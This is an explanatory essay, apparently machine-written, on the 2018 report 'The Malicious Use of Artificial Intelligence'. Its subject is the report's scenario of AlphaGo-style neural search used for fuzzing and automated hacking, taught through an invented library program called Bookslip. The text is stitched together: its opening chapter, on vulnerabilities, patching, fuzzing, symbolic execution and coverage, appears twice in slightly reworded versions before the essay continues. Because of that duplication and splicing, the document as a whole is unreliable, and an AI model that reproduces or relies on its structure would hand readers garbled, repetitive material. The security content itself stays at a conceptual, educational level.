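# AI for automated hacking: the 2018 warning about AlphaGo-style search for software flaws

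## Software flaws and how they are found

Early in 2018, people in two different fields were asking whether a computer could search for security flaws in software the way AlphaGo searches for moves in the board game Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looks ahead through possible continuations of a game, using neural networks to pick out the ones worth examining. In January, *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh, 2018) compared deciding what to try next on a program under test with choosing the next move in chess or Go. In both cases a best strategy may exist, but nobody knows it, so one has to play many times. In February, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which imagined criminals with such a tool.

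We need to know what software flaws are and how people were already finding them before we can judge whether such a search could find them, and what would follow if criminals had it.

### From mistake to exploit

An invented program, Bookslip, handles reservations for a village library. Readers send it slips, small files containing a card number, a book title and, for books from other libraries, a check number. The code for books from other libraries sets aside 40 characters of memory for the title. Its programmer assumed that no title would be longer, so the code does not test the length. When a longer title arrives, the extra characters overwrite the next stretch of memory, where Bookslip records whether the sender is a reader or a librarian. Most long titles overwrite this record with nonsense and crash the program. A title with the right ending would change the record to "librarian",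 and Bookslip would then show the sender what the library's other users have been reading.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not permit. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities; nobody gains anything if Bookslip misspells "overdue", for example. The title with the right ending is an *exploit*, an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A change that makes Bookslip refuse titles over 40 characters is a *patch*. While Bookslip's maintainers do not know about the vulnerability, and so no fix exists, it is a *zero-day*, so called because they have had zero days to fix it.

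Definitions of these terms vary somewhat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *vulnerability* covers weak procedures and controls as well as mistakes in code. Google's threat analysts use "zero-day" more narrowly, for a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Using that definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. The count leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited yet and those whose exploitation nobody has noticed.

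### The life of a flaw

Flaws like the one in Bookslip seldom come from a single change to the code. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues (2023) found that it takes at least four changes, on average, before a vulnerability is fully in place, and that developers with a heavy workload make most of those changes, often during maintenance. The flaw in Bookslip may have developed like this. The first version took titles only from an on-screen form that stopped at 40 characters, so a second check seemed unnecessary. Years later, somebody added slips that arrive as files, and their titles bypassed the form's limit.

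In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) used the change histories of 11 open-source projects to estimate how long 5,914 vulnerabilities had stayed in the code. The average was about four years, but it varied widely between projects. It was around two years for Chromium, the code base beneath Google's Chrome browser, and around seven for OpenSSL, an encryption library. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that an old flaw is about as likely to disappear in the coming year as a new one. With an average of four years, half the flaws would be gone after about 2.8 years and about 8% would remain after ten. These estimates cover only flaws that were eventually found and fixed, and nobody can measure how long the others last.

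Suppose a student who borrows from the library notices the crash and writes privately to the two volunteers who maintain Bookslip. This is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker first so that the flaw can be fixed before it is made public. As Alexopoulos and colleagues point out, the maker can then announce the flaw and the patch together, so the flaw is never public without a fix available.

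The patch is short. Iannone and colleagues found that most fixes add checks on inputs, which Bookslip lacked. But the patch protects only the libraries that install it, and publishing it can increase the risk to the others for a while, since anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the mistake. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, warn that risk usually rises once a vulnerability is public, because attackers are then more likely to write exploits for it. They also explain that sensible organisations still delay patches because installing one may mean shutting a system down during a scheduled outage, because staff want to test it first, or because other software needs an update before the patch will work. The makers of old products may never issue a patch.

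Intruders often do not need a zero-day, because they can use an old flaw that many people have not patched. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on the yearly breach report of the telecoms company Verizon, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers already use, and the 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of those, down from 38%. According to the company's own announcement, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. For the first time in the report's 19 years, that was more than began with stolen passwords and other credentials.

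### Reading, fuzzing and solving

The oldest way to find a flaw is to read the code. A reviewer who knows what Bookslip is for can spot mistakes that no automatic test would register. For example, Bookslip might send a reader's full borrowing history to whatever e-mail address the slip gives. Nothing would crash and no input would look odd, because the flaw is in the design. Charrier and colleagues note that makers find such flaws harder to detect because the software behaves as designed. However, reading a large program takes too long. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 4.3 million lines of code. At a thousand lines a day, one person would need almost twelve years to read it, and the code would have changed long before the end.

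In *fuzzing*, a machine runs the program on very many varied inputs and watches for failures, instead of a person reading the code. The term dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that feeds streams of random characters to another program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs drawn from a range that extends beyond what the program expects. That range could include a 41-character title for a program that expects at most 40 characters.

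In practice, purely random inputs find few flaws, because most programs reject malformed input immediately. A tester therefore gives the fuzzer some real slips to start from. The fuzzer alters them slightly, runs Bookslip on each altered version, records any failure, keeps the versions that made Bookslip do something new, and alters those in turn. After each run, a separate piece of software, the *bug oracle*, checks whether anything forbidden has happened. Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much they observe: a black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, a white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals in full, and a grey-box fuzzer collects partial information that takes little computation to gather, such as which parts of the code ran, so that it has time to test more inputs.

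A fuzzer can run overnight unattended and test inputs that a programmer didn't expect, such as a very long title, but it produces many results that somebody has to sort. *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (Saavedra, Rodhouse and colleagues, 2019) describes this sorting as largely manual, since one mistake can cause crashes in many places that look nothing alike. For *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each pairing, and got 341,595 bug reports. Automatic grouping cut these to 409, and two engineers then cut those to 235 distinct bugs. No fuzzer found anything in seven of the programs, although the researchers had picked versions that were likely to contain bugs.

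Fuzzers do especially badly with narrow doors. Suppose Bookslip enters its other-libraries part only if the check number equals twice the card number plus 7, a guard against typing errors. If the check number can take 2³² values, about 4.3 billion, then for any given card exactly one of them is right. A fuzzer that guesses a thousand times a second would need some 50 days, on average, to get in once. (With a genuine other-libraries slip to start from, it would be inside at once and would only have to lengthen the title. A good deal of the skill in fuzzing lies in choosing the starting examples.)

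*Symbolic execution* deals with narrow doors by algebra. It means analysing a program by working out which conditions an input must meet to reach each part of the code. Instead of actual numbers the analysis carries symbols: *c* for the card number, *k* for the check number, *t* for the length of the title. Whenever the program makes a decision, the analysis splits in two and writes down what must be true on each side. On the path that leads to the Bookslip crash it ends up with

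*k* = 2*c* + 7 and *t* > 40.

A second program, called a constraint solver, looks for values that satisfy both conditions, such as *c* = 1, *k* = 9 and *t* = 41. This takes a moment, whereas guessing took weeks. If no values fit, the solver can sometimes prove it, which rules out that path. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to the mid-1970s and reports that Microsoft used it to find bugs that other methods had missed. These made up nearly 30% of the bugs found by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7.

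Symbolic execution is hard to use on large programs because the number of paths grows so quickly, a problem called path explosion. Each decision can double the number of paths, so thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row can give over a billion, and each pass through a loop adds more. The conditions can also become too hard for the solver, particularly when they involve more than simple sums, and real programs call on other software whose workings the analysis cannot follow. Baldoni and colleagues think exhaustive analysis is unlikely to work beyond small applications. Nearly a decade later, *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still identifies solving the conditions as the main bottleneck. Testers therefore combine symbolic execution with ordinary runs of the program. They run it on a real input, note the decisions it makes, reverse one of them, and ask the solver for an input that would go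 the other way.

### Coverage as a measure of progress

Most hours of fuzzing find no bug, and the tester can't tell from that whether the program is sound or the fuzzer is ineffective. Testers therefore also measure *coverage*, the share of a program's code that a set of test inputs has caused to run. If Bookslip has 1,000 lines and the slips so far have caused 620 of them to run, coverage is 62%. (Researchers count branches, the two sides of each decision, more often than lines.) Coverage is useful because a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs, and because it can be measured after every input, while bugs turn up rarely. Many fuzzers also use coverage to guide their search, keeping the inputs that reach new code.

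Code coverage is only a stand-in for the number of bugs a fuzzer finds, and researchers have argued for years about how good a stand-in it is. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) argues that there is no fundamental reason why more coverage should mean more bugs found, and that the correlation may be weak. Böhme and colleagues found a very strong correlation in their experiment. But when they ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the two rankings matched only moderately, so the fuzzer that covers the most code may not find the most bugs. The rank correlation was 0.49 after a day of fuzzing, where 1 would be a perfect match.

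*In Bugs We Trust?*, a July 2026 paper by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, tested how consistently bug counts rank fuzzers. The researchers split the test programs into random halves and ranked the fuzzers by the bugs they found in each half. The two rankings agreed only weakly. A coverage ranking from one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than a bug ranking did. On a second collection of programs, built for counting bugs, the two kinds of ranking predicted about equally well. Bugs are so sparse that luck strongly affects which fuzzers find them. I therefore take the earlier disagreement between coverage and bug rankings, which looked like a mark against coverage, to be partly noise in the bug counts.

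## Software flaws and how they are found

Early in 2018, people in two different fields were asking whether a computer could search for security flaws in software the way AlphaGo searches for moves in the board game Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looks ahead through possible continuations of a game and uses neural networks to pick the ones worth examining. In January, Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing*, compared choosing what to try next when testing a program with choosing the next move in chess or Go. A best strategy may exist, but nobody knows it, so one has to play many times. In February, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors imagined criminals using such a tool in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

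To judge whether such a search could find flaws, and what would follow if criminals had it, readers first need to know what a flaw is and how people were already finding them.

### From mistake to exploit

Bookslip is an invented program that a village library uses to handle reservations. Readers send it slips, small files containing a card number, a book title and, for books from other libraries, a check number. The part of Bookslip that deals with other libraries sets aside 40 characters of memory for the title. Its programmer assumed that no title would be longer, so the program does not check the title's length. When a longer title arrives, the extra characters overwrite the next stretch of memory, where Bookslip records whether the sender is a reader or a librarian. Most long titles leave nonsense there and the program crashes. A title with the right ending would leave the mark for "librarian",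 and Bookslip would then show the sender what everyone in the village has been reading.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a mistake in software that lets someone make it do something its owner does not permit. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. If Bookslip misspells "overdue", for example, nobody can use the error to do anything forbidden. The title with the right ending is an *exploit*, an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Here, it would make Bookslip refuse titles over 40 characters. While Bookslip's maintainers do not know about the vulnerability and no patch exists, it is called a *zero-day* because they have had zero days to fix it.

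Definitions of "vulnerability" and "zero-day" vary. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers weak procedures and controls as well as mistakes in code. Google's threat analysts use "zero-day" more narrowly, for a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses that definition and reports 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. The count excludes flaws that nobody has exploited yet and those whose exploitation nobody has noticed.

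### The life of a flaw

Mistakes like the one in Bookslip seldom come from a single change. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues (2023) found that it takes at least four changes to the code, on average, to introduce a vulnerability fully, and that developers with a heavy workload make most of those changes, often during maintenance. Perhaps the first version of Bookslip took titles only from an on-screen form that stopped at 40 characters, so a second check seemed pointless. Years later, somebody may have added slips that arrive as files, which bypass the form and its limit.

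Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, used the change histories of 11 open-source projects to estimate how long 5,914 vulnerabilities had stayed in the code. The average was about four years, with a wide spread between projects. It was around two years for Chromium, the code base beneath Google's Chrome browser, and around seven for OpenSSL, an encryption library. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that an old flaw is about as likely to disappear in the coming year as a new one. With an average of four years, half the flaws would be gone after some 2.8 years and about 8% would remain after ten. These figures cover only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed, and nobody can measure how long the others last.

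Suppose a student who borrows from the library notices the crash and writes privately to the two volunteers who maintain Bookslip. This is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker about a flaw before making it public. As Alexopoulos and colleagues point out, the maker can then announce the flaw and the patch together, so the flaw is not public before a patch is available.

The patch is short. Iannone and colleagues found that most fixes add new code with further checks on inputs, which Bookslip lacked. But the patch does not protect a library that has not installed it, and publishing it can increase the risk for a while, since anyone can compare the old version with the new and find the mistake. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, warn that risk usually rises once a vulnerability is public, because attackers are more likely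 to write exploits for it. They also explain why sensible organisations still wait. Installing a patch may mean shutting a system down, so staff hold it back until a scheduled outage, or they may want to test it first or need to update other software too. For old products, the maker may never issue a patch.

Known flaws often stay unpatched for weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on the telecoms company Verizon's yearly breach report, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers already use, and the 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of those, down from 38%. Verizon's own announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited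 vulnerability. That was more than began with stolen credentials, for the first time in the report's 19 years. An intruder often doesn't need a zero-day, because an old flaw works if enough people haven't installed the patch.

### Reading, fuzzing and solving

The most direct way to find a flaw is to read the code. A reviewer who knows what Bookslip is for can spot mistakes that an automatic test would miss. For example, Bookslip might be designed to send a reader's full borrowing history to whatever e-mail address the slip gives. Nothing would crash and no input would look odd. Charrier and colleagues note that makers find flaws of this sort harder to detect because the software behaves as designed. But a large program can take too long to read. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 4.3 million lines of code. At a thousand lines a day, one person would need almost twelve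 years to read it, and the code would have changed long before the end.

In *fuzzing*, a machine runs a program on very many varied inputs and watches for failures, instead of a person reading the code. The term dates from 1990, when researchers used "fuzz" for a program that feeds streams of random characters to another program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs drawn from a range that extends beyond what its developers expected. A 41-character title would be one such unexpected input if the developers had planned for at most 40 characters.

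Purely random inputs find few flaws because most programs reject them immediately, so a tester gives the fuzzer some real slips to start from. The fuzzer alters them slightly, runs Bookslip on each altered version, and records any failures. It keeps the versions that made Bookslip do something new and alters those in turn. Separate software, called the *bug oracle*, checks after each run whether anything forbidden has happened. Manès and colleagues sort fuzzers by how much they observe: a black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, a white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, and a grey-box fuzzer collects partial information that is quick to collect, such as which parts of the code ran, leaving time to test more inputs.

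A fuzzer can run all night and try titles longer than the programmer expected, but somebody has to sort the many results it produces. Saavedra, Rodhouse and colleagues (2019), in *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing*, describe this sorting as largely manual, since one mistake can cause crashes that look nothing alike in many places. For *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each pairing, and got 341,595 bug reports. Automatic grouping reduced these to 409, and two engineers then narrowed them to 235 distinct bugs. No fuzzer found anything in seven of the programs, although the researchers had picked versions with a record of bugs.

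Fuzzers do especially badly with narrow doors. Suppose Bookslip enters its other-libraries part only if the check number equals twice the card number plus 7, a guard against typing errors. If the check number can take 2³² values, about 4.3 billion, then for any given card exactly one of them is right. A fuzzer that guesses a thousand times a second would need some 50 days, on average, to get in once. (With a genuine other-libraries slip to start from, it would be inside at once and would only have to lengthen the title, so the choice of starting examples matters a great deal.)

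*Symbolic execution* deals with narrow doors by algebra. It means analysing a program by working out which conditions an input must meet to reach each part of the code. Instead of actual numbers the analysis carries symbols: *c* for the card number, *k* for the check number, *t* for the length of the title. Whenever the program reaches a decision, the analysis splits in two and records what must be true on each side. On the path that leads to the Bookslip crash it ends up with

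*k* = 2*c* + 7 and *t* > 40.

A second program, a constraint solver, looks for values that satisfy both conditions and returns, say, *c* = 1, *k* = 9 and *t* = 41. This takes a moment, whereas guessing took weeks. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to the mid-1970s and reports that at Microsoft it accounted for nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Other methods had missed these bugs.

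Symbolic execution is hard to apply to large programs. Each decision can double the number of paths through the program, so thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row can give over a billion, and each pass through a loop adds more. This growth is called path explosion. The conditions can also become too hard for the solver, and real programs call on other software whose workings the analysis cannot follow. Baldoni and colleagues think an exhaustive analysis is unlikely to go beyond small applications. Nearly a decade later, *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still lists solving the conditions as the main bottleneck. Testers therefore combine methods. They run the program on a real input, record the decisions it makes, reverse one of them, and use the solver to find an input that would go the other way.

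### Coverage as a measure of progress

Fuzzing often finds no bug at all, which could mean either that the program is sound or that the fuzzer is useless. Testers therefore measure *coverage*, the share of a program's code that a set of test inputs has caused to run. If Bookslip has 1,000 lines and the slips so far have caused 620 of them to run, coverage is 62%. (Researchers often count branches, the two sides of each decision, rather than lines.) Coverage is useful because a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code that it never runs, and because testers can measure it after every input, while bugs turn up rarely. Many fuzzers also use coverage to guide their search, keeping the inputs that reached new code.

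Code coverage is only a stand-in for the number of bugs found, and researchers disagree about how good a stand-in it is. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) argues that there is no fundamental reason why more coverage should mean more bugs found, and that the correlation may be weak. Böhme and colleagues found a very strong correlation in their experiment. Yet when they ranked ten fuzzers by coverage and again by bugs found, the rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.49 after a day of fuzzing (1 would be a perfect match), so the fuzzer with the most coverage may not find the most bugs.

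In July 2026, Madadi, Lee, Böhme and colleagues tested the reliability of bug rankings in *In Bugs We Trust?*. They split the test programs into random halves and ranked the fuzzers by bugs found on each half. The two rankings agreed only weakly. A coverage ranking from one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than a bug ranking did. On a second collection of programs, built for counting bugs, the two kinds of ranking predicted about equally well. Bugs are so sparse that luck strongly affects which fuzzer finds them, so the earlier disagreement between coverage and bug rankings, which had seemed to count against coverage, was probably at least partly noise in the bug counts.

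Coverage is a decent way to choose between fuzzers, but it is much weaker evidence that a program is safe. It records that a line ran, not which values it ran on, so the faulty part of Bookslip may run every day on titles like *Emma* and count as fully covered while the mistake in it goes unnoticed. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), a study of a million fuzzing sessions, found that coverage climbs fastest early on. Many bugs can still appear later. Böhme and colleagues cite an older experiment in which more than half the bugs appeared in the last two thirds of the run, while coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

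### Who is looking

Software makers search their own products for flaws. Manès and colleagues list Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among those that routinely fuzz their software, and the largest industrial fuzzing platforms use more than 100,000 machines. Independent researchers, states that want flaws for espionage, and companies that sell spyware also search for them. Of the 2025 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues could attribute, they linked more to spyware companies than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began tracking. Financially motivated criminals accounted for nine, up from five in 2024. These figures are rough because they leave out the groups that hide best.

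All these people can use the same methods and find the same flaws. The slip that crashes Bookslip shows the volunteers which line to fix. It also gives a snoop somewhere to start, though the snoop would still have to work out the title with the right ending. The method is *dual use*, meaning that it can serve harmful or beneficial ends, and nothing in the slip determines which. According to Manès and colleagues, attackers were already using fuzzing routinely when defenders took it up to try to find the flaws first.

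## What the 2018 report claimed

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical scenario in which the next improvement in fuzzing reaches defenders at large companies first, and criminals adopt it a year or two later. The scenario is three paragraphs long and contains the main text's only mention of AlphaGo. Journalists soon shortened it further and changed the claim.

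### A workshop in Oxford

The 2018 report began as a workshop on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired it. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and the participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group returned on the second day and voted on which defences looked useful and tractable. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), by three of the report's co-authors, mentions almost a year of sustained work on the text.

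The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so outsiders can't tell who thought of comparing a fuzzer with AlphaGo. Three DeepMind researchers attended, but none is among the report's 26 authors, who came from 14 institutions according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). The digital-rights group EFF released the report jointly with the universities and others, and was particularly concerned about how AI and insecure computers would interact.

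The 2018 report covered only AI that already existed, at least as an early demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, by about February 2023. It also covered only deliberate harm, where a person or organisation uses AI, or tampers with someone else's, to undermine other people's security. It excluded accidents, mass unemployment, and rival developers neglecting safety because they are in a hurry.

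The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, is less precise than the report about the five-year limit. It refers to the coming decade and quotes the co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on "the next five to ten years". Neither document predicts when an attack will happen. The report's limit applies to the technology, and criminals may take longer to use it.

Brundage and colleagues also hedged the scenarios, which are "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Some might turn out to be technically impossible in five years, and others might never happen even if they were possible. The whole analysis concerns the attacks that are likely if nobody develops adequate defences, and the co-authors still disagreed about many things when they published. The warning is therefore hard to test by counting attacks, though the separate steps of the reasoning are easier to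 check. If no attack like the one in the story had ever happened, the authors could reply that the defences had worked.

### Two threats and one story

The report lists two digital threats that concern software flaws. In the first, "automation of vulnerability discovery", AI uses the patterns of past vulnerabilities to find new ones faster and to write exploits for them. The second, "more sophisticated automation of hacking", covers the rest of an intruder's work, such as choosing targets, avoiding detection and adapting when the target changes its behaviour. AI might do this alone or alongside people. The authors acknowledged that software could already exploit flaws without supervision, but they expected AI to do it better than earlier tools and ultimately, "though perhaps not for some time", better than humans.

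Either threat could arrive without the other. A program might find the flaw in Bookslip without ever breaking into a library, while another might use an old flaw to break into a thousand libraries.

The story about the WannaLaugh ransomware appears under the heading on automated hacking, but it starts with finding flaws. Just before it, the report describes a system that learns from past vulnerabilities, much as a reviewer who has seen many missing length checks learns to recognise the next one. In the story, neural networks steer a fuzzer instead.

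A fuzzer testing Bookslip may soon have kept thousands of slips, with no good way to choose between them. In the report's scenario, neural networks pick out the "interesting" states of a program, where a state is the point a run has reached and the contents of memory at that moment. For example, one slip might reach the part of Bookslip that handles other libraries, while the program rejects fifty others, each in a slightly new way. A good network would send the fuzzer back to the slip that reached that part. Brundage and colleagues compare this with AlphaGo, whose networks pick out "interesting" positions among all the possible games of Go.

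In the report's scenario, major corporations and parts of some Western governments benefit first, as their well-defended systems become safer. After a year or two, organised criminals in eastern Europe adopt the same methods. They release WannaLaugh, which locks people's devices until they pay, and keep updating it with dozens of new exploits that the fuzzers have found. Fully patched operating systems and browsers mostly withstand it, but most connected household gadgets and older phones and laptops do not. The malware infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each in bitcoin.

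The epidemic ends only when updates to modern operating systems and browsers make users' machines look for infected devices and break into them to remove the malware. This wrecks millions more devices, and heating, ventilation and lighting fail in many places.

The name plays on WannaCry, real ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, three months after the workshop. WannaCry exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Many machines still lacked the patch, so the attack didn't need a neural network.

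WannaLaugh depends on missing patches more than it first appears. If the criminals' fuzzers were finding flaws that nobody else knew about, even a fully patched phone would have no patch for them. The 2018 report doesn't explain why such phones mostly hold out. Presumably the large companies have already run the same kind of search and fixed what it found (newer systems also have protections that make a flaw harder to exploit). If so, the defenders find the flaws first, and the victims are people who never get the patches.

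### "Technologies such as AlphaGo"

The co-authors' publicity mostly left AlphaGo out. In their summary for OpenAI, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei describe criminals who combine neural networks with fuzzing to make viruses that generate exploits automatically. The University of Cambridge announcement lists automated hacking among the expected attacks but doesn't mention AlphaGo. *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018), an article by the German international broadcaster DW, also uses the phrase "automated hacking attacks" near the top.

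The BBC's *AI ripe for exploitation, experts warn* also mentions AlphaGo. The first near-future scenario it lists is that hackers could use "technologies such as AlphaGo" to find patterns in data and new exploits in code. The article leaves out the fuzzer and the year or two in which only the defenders have the method. It also presents AlphaGo as something hackers might use, whereas the original used it as a comparison.

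Journalists alone should not be blamed for this. The BBC attributed the list to Avin, who had spoken to its reporter. The line about AlphaGo is not in quotation marks, so the wording could be Avin's or a paraphrase. Information Age's *Threats posed by AI must be addressed, experts warn* has nearly the same sentence but credits it to the 2018 report, which contains nothing like it.

The short version is wrong if taken literally, because AlphaGo's networks take in a Go position and cannot read a program. The search method might carry over to software, but someone would have to build and train a new system around it. Both articles also present the scenarios as ways AI could turn "rogue", although the report covered only misuse by people.

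It is understandable that games came to represent the whole subject. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Bobby Filar of the security company Endgame, a co-author of the 2018 report, described it on The CyberWire's podcast *Research Saturday 5.12.18* (2018) as treating a problem "like a game", and said the idea comes up quite a bit in the report. Brundage and colleagues do mention it often, mainly as a way for malicious software to learn to escape detection, but not in the WannaLaugh story.

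### The argument in five steps

The authors never number their reasoning about software flaws. The story and the analysis around it come to roughly this:

1. Finding a flaw is a search through a very large number of possible inputs and program states.
2. Neural networks that learn where to look make the search much more productive, as they did in Go.
3. The improved tools spread, and criminals have them a year or two after the large companies.
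4. Many devices still lack the patches by then, and some never get them.
5. So, unless defences improve, criminals can harm a very large number of people.

Brundage and colleagues offer little support for the step from Go to software beyond the comparison itself. Elsewhere, they say a task is more promising for AI if it can be perfectly simulated, gives early signals of progress, comes with plenty of data on people doing it successfully, or requires no common sense. They don't apply this list to flaw-finding, which would fit it only partly. Bookslip is its own perfect simulation, since a tester can run it on any slip, and coverage gives an early but imperfect signal of progress. But it takes some common sense to see that Bookslip should not send a reader's borrowing history to a stranger.

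The story cites one source for neural networks in fuzzing, Microsoft's *Neural fuzzing*, in which William Blum described a 2017 research project. The system was meant to improve on traditional fuzzing by learning from past experience, and early experiments were promising. The idea therefore met the report's condition that a technology should exist at least as an early demonstration, but the project was thin support for a tool that produces dozens of new exploits.

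They had a better case that the tools would spread. Other researchers often reproduced new AI algorithms within days or weeks, and many papers came with their code. Criminal groups had been quick to adopt bitcoin for ransom payments, and well-resourced attackers could steal code that developers kept secret. However, turning a published algorithm into a working tool takes more work, and a company may keep its best fuzzer to itself. The authors accept that the less a developer shares, the more skill and computing power others need to catch up. Their estimate of "a year or two" seems to be a guess, since they give no calculation for it.

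The 2018 report described a patching problem that was already easy to see. It said that most users remained vulnerable even to simple attacks on unpatched systems, despite years of warnings. It also gave a reason to expect this to last: the people harmed by an insecure device often can't fix it. If criminals take over thousands of badly made cameras and use them to knock a hospital's website offline, the hospital can't patch the cameras. Verizon's 2026 figures on slow patching suggest that the problem did last.

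Even if all of this is right, flaws and unpatched devices alone aren't enough to cause mass harm. Somebody has to turn the flaws into attacks that work on many kinds of device, keep the operation hidden, and collect the money. The scenario doesn't explain how WannaLaugh's makers do this. The explanation has to come from the report's second threat, the automation of hacking itself, and the same list includes AI that handles payments and negotiates with ransomware victims.

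### Cheap copies

The report expects larger attacks because of some general properties of AI. It calls a system *efficient* if, once trained and deployed, it does a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could. (Training it may take far more time and data than a human learner would need.) It calls a system *scalable* if more computing power or more copies would let it do the task many more times. Face recognition is the report's example of both. Once the system exists, its owner can apply it to many cameras for much less than the wages of analysts watching the screens.

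If efficient systems spread, more people can afford a given attack. If the systems are also scalable, people who could already carry out the attack can do it far more often. Some targets that were never worth attacking also become worthwhile. Suppose a specialist would charge €10,000 for a month's work on Bookslip, and the village library's records would sell for only €200, so nobody would attack it. If an automated search did the same job for €50, it would be profitable to rob that library and every other library that uses Bookslip.

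Skilled labour was scarce, at least among defenders. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 82% of decision-makers, in organisations across eight countries, reported a shortage of cybersecurity skills. They expected automation to relieve attackers of the same kind of shortage.

Attackers also face a trade-off between scale and effectiveness, which the report illustrates with phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to get information or money. Ordinary phishing sends one crude message to a huge number of people and makes a profit even though hardly anyone falls for it. Spear phishing uses a message written for one person, after research into that person's friends and colleagues. It works much better, but the research takes skilled work, so nobody can do it for millions of people. AI that did the research and writing would weaken the trade-off, so attacks could be both numerous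 and well aimed.

WannaLaugh illustrates only part of this. The attack is enormous but untargeted, and every victim gets the same demand for €300. The story is about the falling cost of exploits, whereas the argument about tailoring applies better to fraud.

None of these properties inherently favours attackers. A company can also run cheap copies of a flaw-finding system on its own code before release, and the report lists this among its reasons for optimism. It analysed whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, but did not claim to settle the question.

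### What the authors could point to in 2018

The 2018 report stated that, to its authors' knowledge, no attack using AI had been publicly documented. The only disclosed offensive uses were experiments by researchers who wanted to improve security. Some popular accounts claimed, on circumstantial evidence, that criminals had already started using AI. The report did not adopt that claim, but it noted that an attack using AI may look just like one carried out by people or simple automation, so the lack of documented cases was only weak evidence that none had happened.

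The 2018 report describes experiments on deception in the most detail. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox built a system that wrote Twitter messages tailored to each user's apparent interests, and many people clicked on the links. Hyrum Anderson and Filar, both co-authors of the report, had worked with others on systems that learned to hide malicious software, or its communications, from the products meant to catch it. These results support the warning about more sophisticated hacking but have little bearing on the comparison with AlphaGo, because none of these systems found a flaw in a program by searching for it. The closest example was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest between automatic hacking systems, whose winner then did poorly against human experts.

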